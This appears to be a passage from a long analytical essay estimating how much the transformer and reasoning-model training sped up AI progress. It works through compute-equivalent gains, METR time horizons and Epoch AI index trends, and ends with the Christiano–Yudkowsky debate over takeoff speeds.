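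The most defensible reading seems to be that the transformer cut training compute at least five- or sixfold compared with the best single models. This comparison excludes ensembles, and the saving is about the same for the big transformer on French as for the base one on German.

### LSTMs and transformers as language models

The transformer became more important in language modelling than in translation. Developers train a language model to predict the next token of human text, so this is also imitation training. The model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 1% chance would have a loss of 4.6. Some loss is irreducible because nobody can predict text perfectly.

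In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of weights, trained on the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. The transformer's advantage therefore depends on the length of the text, and tests on short passages will tend to understate it. Because the comparison matched networks by size instead of compute, the result doesn't translate directly into a compute-equivalent gain.

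*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that gain from published results. The study fitted an equation to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 103 were transformers. The equation predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and date, and multiplies the prediction by a constant if the model is a transformer. The fitted constant reduces loss by 5.4%. Because loss falls slowly as compute rises, this reduction is equivalent to using 9.6 times the compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 34.5. An earlier version of the paper estimated 7.2 times, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, which is the source of the often-quoted range of 3 to 46.

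A 9.6-fold gain equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate the study found. Language models were also improving because developers used more compute. The study estimates the combined growth from both sources at about 22 billion-fold in nine years, and at that rate a 9.6-fold gain takes about ten months. Both figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

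For these estimates, the researchers assumed that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. They also tried equations in which the exponents varied over time, and these fitted the data nearly as well, so the published results don't rule out a gain that grows with scale. The study also didn't adjust for passage length.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put the gain higher, at 20 to 50 times. They took both figures from the 2017 translation results and ran no experiments with LSTMs. The lower figure comes from comparing the base transformer with the ConvS2S ensemble on German (they describe it as French but use the training compute for German). The higher figure comes from comparing the big transformer with the same ensemble on French. Using the best single model instead of the ensemble reduces the range to about 5 to 6 times.

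More usefully, Sanderson and colleagues distinguish advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute, and they put the transformer in the second group. Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, argues in the newsletter article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that most of the historical gain came from compute-dependent advances. The group's own experiments support this only weakly. The researchers trained models with about 50 and 110 million weights and tested two later changes to attention that they expected to help at large scale. Both changes made the models less efficient, though only slightly in the larger one. The combined gain from three changes that were supposed to help equally at any scale fell from 3.5 times in the smaller model to 1.8 times in the larger one.

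### Two power laws with different exponents

Gundlach and colleagues tested scale-dependence directly in the latest revision of their paper, whose figures differ from those in the 2025 version. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. The largest had about one-fiftieth as many weights as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. For each architecture, they tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, by trying eight values at each of 11 sizes.

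They trained two kinds of transformer. The modern one has the components developers commonly use today, and the "retro" one replaces four of these with older versions to approximate the 2017 design. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the original switch from that of later refinements.

For each kind of network, Gundlach and colleagues took the best loss achieved at each level of compute C, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law:

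loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

| Network | α | A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, and the LSTM's is clearly smaller. To see what that does to the gain, rearrange the formula to give the compute needed for a chosen loss:

C = (A ÷ (loss − 1.9))^(1/α)

| Loss | Loss above 1.9 | LSTM compute | Modern transformer compute | Gain |
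|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 3.4 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 1.25 × 10^15 | 6.8 |
| 4.4 | 2.5 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 25 |
| 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 8.3 × 10^18 | about 210 |

Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9 and 29 at the first two losses. The small differences probably come from rounding in the published exponents. The third row is an extrapolation well beyond the experiments.

The gap grows because each further improvement takes more compute with an LSTM than with a transformer. Halving the part of the loss above 1.9 takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer (2^(1/0.093)) and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM (2^(1/0.067)). Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's gain by about 18.

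Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to estimate a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. They describe the 77-fold gain as slightly larger than earlier estimates, including a 60-fold gain that they attribute to *Algorithmic progress in language models*. But the 60-fold figure appears to be Hernandez and Brown's translation result, which covers three years of improvements. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a gain of about 10-fold for the transformer, so the disagreement is larger than Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

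The factor of 352 is based on the assumption that developers divided their compute between model size and data as Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020. Switching to Chinchilla scaling, a better rule published in 2022, multiplies the gain by another 3.7, to about 1,300. All the other innovations in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate together contribute a factor of only 2.6.

These figures also depend on which method's compute is held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain at the compute used by the old method, here the LSTM. If the LSTM uses the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their published curves give a gain of about 230. The curves give roughly 1,300 only if the transformer uses that budget.

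### How far the curves can be trusted

The experiments used far less compute than was used in 2023. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the largest transformer used about 2 × 10^17 operations, so the figure of 352 requires extending the lines to about 65,000 times as much compute. Over that range, small errors in the slopes change the result greatly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 from all innovations by 2023. This total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they made the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger and kept the predicted loss at 10^16 operations fixed. It ranged from 17 to 2.16 million when they kept the coefficient A fixed instead.

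The figure of 352 is best treated as an illustration. The figures of 7.9 and 29 are much better supported, and they are enough to show that the gain grew within or close to the range of the experiments.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that more extensive tuning at every size could narrow the gap or change the exponent. For example, removing the dropout that an earlier study recommended lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

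The baseline LSTM had a single layer, whereas GNMT had eight in its encoder and eight in its decoder. A single layer was reasonable for such small networks, since Gundlach and colleagues found that adding a second worsened the results at every size and reduced the exponent. It is much less clear whether a single layer would still be reasonable for networks a thousand times larger. The researchers also left out later LSTM variants, some of which might have scaled better.

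The short passages probably bias the comparison in the other direction, against the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, an eighth of the length Kaplan and colleagues used, and the transformer's advantage lies mostly in later tokens. A test with longer passages might have found a larger gap from the start.

Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture affects the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite work from 2017, and work on translation from 2022, that found little difference between architectures. They also cite a 2021 study of speech models in which transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. Their own result is the most direct evidence for language modelling, but it comes from one set of experiments on very small networks.

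### How much better data explains

Researchers improved their training text as well as their networks, and most estimates of algorithmic progress can't separate the two. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate them by experiment. For the years from 2019 to 2025, they took a representative public recipe for building a model and a representative public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 operations. Because losses on different texts aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

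Better data helped as much as 12.0 times the compute would have, and better recipes as much as 3.7 times. The two improvements were mostly independent, since a good recipe helped about as much with old data as with new.

Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their result doesn't measure the gain from replacing LSTMs. It concerns later progress, for which Gundlach and colleagues offer a competing account. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in about a decade. Gundlach and colleagues can explain a factor of 3,360, mostly through the growing gains from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which leaves a factor of 6.5. Data improvements worth 12 times the compute would more than fill that gap, although the two studies cover different years and use different tests. If data contributed that much, either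 the 22,000-fold estimate is too low or the growing gains were smaller than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

There are also reasons to think 12 is too high for the largest models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity and so benefit most from carefully chosen text, while a large model can train on plenty of mediocre text without much harm. They add that many improvements to the recipe mattered because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test at 10^19 operations can't detect.

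A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post whose writer disclaims expertise in the subject, gives a similar picture. The cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fell nearly 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later. The post suggests this might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering optimisations and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but data is again the largest. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* also raises the possibility that data quality accounts for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

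### Level jump, slope change or scale-dependent gain

The initial jump was modest. In translation, the transformer was close to the trend for single models, and in language modelling its estimated gain equalled ten months to two years of progress. A forecaster in 2017 would have seen a translation system that performed better and needed less compute to train, but little sign of how much more valuable it would become.

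There is weak evidence of a slope change. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared the pace of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but most of the difference disappeared when any of the other years was used as the dividing line. The researchers found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, and warned that they could easily have missed a smaller one with their data.

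The record best fits a gain from the transformer that depends on scale. This explains why the transformer looked like an ordinary improvement in 2017 and why estimates of its value, which refer to different amounts of compute, differ so much. It also fits the small effect of later refinements. Gundlach and colleagues found that undoing four of them together made a small transformer only 1.33 times less efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a factor of 3.55.

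Plotted over time, such a gain can easily look like a change in slope. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at that pace, a transformer's gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year even if nobody improves the transformer.

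## From 2024: reasoning models and reinforcement learning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, and the full version of o1 followed in December. Earlier leading language models had learned mainly from human text and ratings. OpenAI gave o1 an extra stage of training, in which it attempted problems and was rewarded for solving them. o1 is the most recent precedent for a switch from imitation to experience, although the switch was only partial.

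### Training on problems with checkable answers

A reasoning model starts with pretraining, in which a transformer learns to predict the next token in a large collection of human text. In the new stage, the developer gives it problems whose answers software can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a program that has to pass certain tests. The model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI (2025) write that OpenAI fine-tuned o1 on examples of reasoning and used reinforcement learning to improve its chains of thought.

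Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model makes four attempts, which earn an average reward of 0.25.

| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits 24 into 20 and 4 | 408 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Guesses at once | 398 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Drops a carried digit | 308 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Multiplies 17 by 25 and forgets to subtract 17 | 425 | 0 | −0.25 |

In a simple version of the algorithm, training moves the model's weights in the direction of

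sum over attempts of [(reward − average reward) × gradient of log(probability of the attempt)]

The gradient is the direction that would make an attempt more likely. Splitting 24 into 20 and 4 therefore becomes more likely and the other three attempts become less likely, even though no one showed the model which method to use. The checker tests only the final answer, so a faulty argument that happens to end in 408 gets the same reward as a sound one.

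If all four attempts fail, every number in the last column is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is why pretraining still matters. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, while one that solves it once in 20 has a 96% chance. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner, but a model that started by writing random text would practically never solve a maths problem.

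The new training stage used little compute at first. Ho and Berg think the early reasoning models they studied most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. In notes on individual models, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning took about a tenth as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. For xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, it estimates between a tenth as much compute as pretraining and the same amount.

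### What the extra training was worth

Ho and Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, probably the model behind o1, would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on a benchmark, then used it to find the compute at which an ordinary GPT model would reach o1's score. Dividing that by GPT-4o's compute gives the compute-equivalent gain.

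Suppose that on some test, each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one). A model scores 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. After reasoning training it scores 75%, or 3 to 1. Without that training, the model would need ten times the compute to do as well, so the gain in compute terms is a factor of 10.

Near the top of the curve, a small difference in score implies a large difference in compute, so a few lucky answers can change the estimate a lot. If the reasoning model had scored 95%, the gain would have been about 480, and at 96%, about 780.

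Ho and Berg calculated a gain of about 9 for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They repeated the calculation on two maths benchmarks and with other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains fell between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. They think this gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks, though one of the main estimates for the transformer is also about tenfold.

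Ho and Berg call the estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to fit the curves to, and some of the pairs are guesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from 3.5 in more than its reasoning training, and OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Some models may also have seen the test questions during training. The curve also probably makes the gain look too small, because it attributes all of the newer GPT models' improvement to compute, although their methods were better too. This makes extra compute look more effective than it was.

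Reasoning models also think for longer before they answer, and this accounts for some of the gain. Ho and Berg could separate the effect of longer thinking from that of training for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can switch its extended thinking on and off. They found that the two contributed roughly equally. Since gains multiply, equal contributions to a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 each.

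Longer thinking takes more compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, which multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. By the usual rule for dividing compute between model size and data, an ordinary model trained with ten times the compute would have about three times as many weights, so producing each token would take about three times as much compute. A reasoning model that matches it by writing 15 times as many tokens would take far less compute to train but about five times as much to run. The compute-equivalent gain measures only the compute saved in training.

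### How far ahead o1 was

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150. In the version of the index that Epoch AI used in September 2026, o1 scored 142.67. When OpenAI released o1, the best non-reasoning model was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 135.16. The best score among non-reasoning models had been rising by about 6 points a year.

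Epoch AI doesn't convert o1's lead into years, but its figures are enough to do so:

(142.67 − 135.16) ÷ 6 = 7.51 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.25 years

The 90% ranges are 140.92 to 143.72 for o1 and 124.33 to 136.92 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Within these ranges, o1's smallest possible lead is 4.0 points, or 0.7 years. Its largest is 13.7 points, or 2.3 years, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already available and the best non-reasoning score therefore can't have been below 130. Using the bottom of Gemini's range instead of 130 would give 19.4 points, or 3.2 years, which is too high.

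All of these figures are well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, which is a very high bar in a field that moves this fast. A ten-year jump would have required a lead of 60 points and a score of about 195. The best model in Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.48 in June 2026.

### Progress after the jump

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether the rate of progress also changed. It uses four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning programming tasks.

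To build the maths index, Epoch AI estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. The model assumes

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is 2 units above it has an 88% chance. A model that solves a few hard questions can therefore rank above one that solves many easy ones.

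Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. Three of them were a single straight line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line that curves slightly upward to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits the past well but forecasts badly.

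On the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, the two separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the smooth curves also predicted individual metrics well, so a gradual acceleration remains possible.

A single straight line fitted WeirdML best, with no acceleration. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But the data include only about a year of models from before the switch, so a change in pace could have gone undetected.

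In Epoch AI's September data, ECI scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The table converts the reasoning models' lead into years of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year.

| Date | Best reasoning model | Best non-reasoning model | Lead in points | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini, 136.64 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.00 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
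| December 2024 | o1, 142.67 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.16 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| February 2025 | o1, 142.67 | GPT-4.5, 137.63 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 | old trend extended, about 144 | about 19 | about 3 |

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained with more compute than o1, briefly narrowed the gap. Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model, so the last row compares Claude Fable 5 with an extension of the old trend. Nobody knows whether non-reasoning models would have kept to that trend. If they had, more than half of the three-year lead would have come from the faster rate rather than the first jump.

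### An acceleration that may have begun before o1

In its earlier analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI searched for the date when progress sped up. It tried 5,000 dates, fitted two lines that met at each one, and kept the date with the smallest errors, which was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 afterwards. The 90% range for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which is still before the first reasoning model. Taken at face value, this means reasoning models didn't start the acceleration.

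But because the two lines have to meet, this method can't represent a sudden jump. If progress had continued at the old rate until September 2024, then jumped and become faster, the fit could approximate the jump only by starting the steeper line too early. The two separate trends in the September 2026 data, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. A real change in September would therefore produce a fitted break in roughly April.

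The scores of non-reasoning models are harder to explain away. GPT-4 scored 126.19 in March 2023, and the best model almost a year later, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.51. Over the next twelve months the best non-reasoning score rose to 137.63. The rate of 6 points a year therefore averages a nearly flat year with one that gained 11 points. At 11 points a year, o1's lead equals eight months of progress instead of fifteen. The flat year could be partly noise, since the 90% range for GPT-4 is about 121 to 130.

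Developers may have begun rewarding models for checkable answers before they released any that reasoned at length. Some later non-reasoning models also learned from reasoning models. Ho and Berg mention that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of a version of R1, its reasoning model. Epoch AI adds that developers made several changes within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. We can't determine from the date of the acceleration which of these changes mattered most.

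### Time horizons from 2023 to 2026

METR's time horizon measures progress in human working time. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI model then gets six tries at every task, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

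These are METR's figures as Epoch AI collected them.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Time horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | no | 18.7 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | yes | 22.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | no | 29.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 39.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | yes | 91.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 137.3 |
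| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | yes | 288.9 |

The first reasoning models hardly stand out here. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than o1-preview. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extrapolating from the October figure at that rate gives 35.5 minutes for December, so o1 was only about one month ahead. On the ECI it was more than a year ahead. Both figures are noisy (METR's range for o1 runs from 18 to 84 minutes), but the size of o1's jump clearly depends on the metric.

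The speed-up during 2024 may come partly from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models were within the 2-to-30-minute range from GPT-4 until October 2024.

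This can't explain the fast progress since then, because o1 and the later record-setting models already had time horizons above 30 minutes. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled about every 3.9 months. The rate depends on the endpoint, and stopping instead at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days earlier, gives a doubling time of 5.4 months. Both doubling times are shorter than seven months.

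Some people had expected a more dramatic effect. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning could produce a time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was just over two hours. Greenblatt concludes that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps, even though developers had greatly increased both the amount of reinforcement learning and the size of their training runs.

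The newest results are from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November. It reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table compares this with the original paper's figure and Greenblatt's for 2024 and 2025.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
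| 2024 | 6.1 months | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 4.4 months | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The faster trend has therefore lasted for about two years since the first reasoning models, and on this measure progress has sped up further. A cruder calculation gives a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, and METR's November update puts public models at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. That is almost five doublings in at most 21 months, or one about every 4.3 months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. (Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a higher press estimate of about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra.)

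METR needed new tasks because the models it tested had become too capable for the old ones to measure well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a rise in the measured time horizon from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months, but the 95% range for the second figure ran from 5.3 hours to 66. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the old tasks. The new set also has a weakness, because most of its human completion times are estimates, according to Faisal.

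Even so, the rate of growth is easier to measure than the time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3, but early and late models would be affected alike. The doubling time could change if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

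The ECI also shows a lasting change. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, so the faster rate held steady. No model released after Claude Fable 5 had beaten it by mid-August 2026, which left the record nearly 3 points below the trend at the start of September. The record had stood for 12 weeks, but it had earlier stood for 15 weeks after o1 without the trend ending.

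There is still reason to doubt that the rate will last. If reinforcement learning uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase it tenfold while multiplying total training compute by only 1.8. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Early reasoning models could therefore improve through an expansion that needed relatively little extra compute, which developers can't repeat. We might expect progress to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, but METR's November results show no sign of this yet.

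### Mathematics, code and everything else

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and rewards are easiest to compute in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI points out that the three metrics that accelerated are concentrated in these two fields, which developers have also targeted. The acceleration may therefore be less general than it looks.

Ho and Berg found that the benefits of reasoning were broad but uneven. They compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection for which they had suitable pairs of models. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, but rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. They rose a great deal in mathematics and barely changed on a creative writing benchmark and on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken.

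Ease of checking doesn't explain every case. Reasoning models also did better on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions, and beat even GPT-4.5, which has a reputation for good writing. But most benchmarks have definite answers because those are easier to mark, so a collection of benchmarks will overstate how widely reasoning helps.

METR's November update included some tasks that need more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, links the weaker results to the difficulty of applying reinforcement learning where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

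Models are improving on these tasks too. According to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few such tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. In other fields, METR has found exponential trends similar to the one in software, though with very different time horizons. The type of task may therefore affect how capable models are more than how fast they improve.

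Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap on real work is very large, using figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their employees give to AI. Faisal reports time horizons at an 80% success rate of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks.

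Much of this gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a company's work often depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with its existing code. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, which matters more for whether the acceleration is general. Four months is barely longer than one doubling time on METR's trend, so it's too early to tell whether performance on real work is improving more slowly or only started lower.

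## The dispute over what these episodes show, 2018 to 2026

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both longtime AI risk researchers, draw opposite lessons from these episodes. Christiano expects AI to keep improving along fairly predictable trends even when its methods change. Yudkowsky thinks a small team could find a much better method and exceed those trends almost immediately. They debated this in September 2021, three years before the first reasoning models, so we can now check a few of their predictions.

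Christiano (2018) had reasoned in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the AI itself, so someone will build the worse version first, and that version would already change the world a great deal. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. But Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap to very powerful AI, at about a third.

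### Neglected fields and crowded ones

Christiano attributed the largest jumps to how little anyone had invested beforehand. In Go, for example, a large team could quickly do what would have taken individual programmers years. He therefore wanted to compare Go ratings with research spending as well as time, and guessed that progress would then look roughly continuous. He admitted he didn't know the history in much detail.

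On this account, other teams in a crowded field have already tried the easy improvements, so one idea rarely puts its inventors far ahead. Christiano counted AlexNet and the transformer as big wins by small groups, but he thought the transformer was a much smaller win than AlexNet and expected later wins to keep getting smaller. He would be surprised if an idea that took little work, compared with everything already done on a problem, helped more than a fourfold increase in compute would. He thought that within a few years even a fourfold gain would be very surprising.

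He already accepted that the transformer counted against his view, because he believed at the time that it had cut the compute needed for translation by a factor of 10 to 100. The most defensible figure is five- or sixfold, which is still over his limit. He also accepted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, counted against his view.

Reasoning models are a better test, because they came three years after Christiano's forecast and in a much better-funded field. Epoch AI's central estimate of their gain is tenfold, well above the forecast's limit, but without the effect of longer thinking it is roughly 3.2-fold, just inside the limit. It's also unclear how much work went into o1, and a very large project wouldn't count as an idea that took little work. The forecast looks overconfident, but these figures are too rough to refute it.

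Measured in years of progress, the jumps shrank from about 11 years for Go and 4 for AlexNet to between one and two for reasoning models. This fits the neglected-field explanation, but a fast-moving field also makes more progress each year, so the number of years would fall even if every new idea were as good as the last.

One critic objected that a defender of this view can always redraw the boundary of the field afterwards. If a small team wins a crowded race with an unfamiliar technology, the defender can say that nobody else was working on that technology. Another participant answered with a test that doesn't depend on the boundary. The view would be wrong if startups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, but there would be little to explain if they earned 10% after averaging in the many failures. The same reasoning applies to machine learning, where people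 picked out AlexNet afterwards as a winner from many attempts.

### What ships and bridges can say about AI

Christiano also relies on the record of other technologies, including the AI Impacts survey. Yudkowsky doubted that this record was relevant. He compared using it to measuring how high various species flew in the age of early hominids to estimate the chance that one would leave the atmosphere.

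Rob Bensinger, who took part in the same discussion, stated the objection more precisely. He considered a hypothetical algorithm, very different from current ones, that could do science as well as a person without much compute. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the world, like a fact of mathematics. Bensinger saw no reason why ships should have grown more abruptly in a world where it exists than in one where it doesn't.

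Ajeya Cotra replied that the survey tests how often people working hard on a technology find an idea that suddenly improves it a lot. The comparison between bridges and AI assumes only that people are trying hard to improve both. She expected Yudkowsky to answer that AI researchers might not all be pushing in the right direction, since they would have succeeded much sooner if they were.

Cotra's reply seems right about why the survey is relevant. We don't know whether Bensinger's algorithm exists, but people would have to find it by the same kind of search that produced other inventions. The survey is still weak evidence compared with anything we know about learning algorithms in particular. Yudkowsky's main example of such knowledge is human evolution. Human brains differ little from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build spaceships, so there must be designs in which a small change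 adds a great many abilities. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, so that ability could jump while the traits under selection changed slowly. Engineers do aim at usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. His reply explains why the human case might not repeat itself, but that case is still evidence that such designs exist.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, drew a more limited conclusion from the history. He argued that when thousands or millions of people contribute, individual ideas, including those in computer science, are mostly small enough to average out. But he thought AI was more likely to cross any given milestone during a period of unusually easy progress, and gave the move of neural networks to graphics processors, with AlexNet, as an example.

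Suppose, for illustration, that a field spends 5% of its time in easy stretches, when it moves five times as fast as usual. It makes 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 units of progress in those stretches for every 0.95 units the rest of the time. A milestone placed at random along that progress has about a 21% chance (0.25 ÷ 1.20) of falling in an easy stretch. That is about four times the stretches' share of the time, but the milestone still falls in an ordinary period about four times out of five. ImageNet fits this pattern, since programs surpassed untrained people with AlexNet and surpassed trained annotators during the fast progress that followed.

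Shulman considered an unprecedented algorithmic leap much less likely. He already expected very fast progress once AI systems start to improve AI. If a theory also requires the largest leap in the history of computer science at the same moment, its probability has to be multiplied by a second small one.

### Continuity in hindsight

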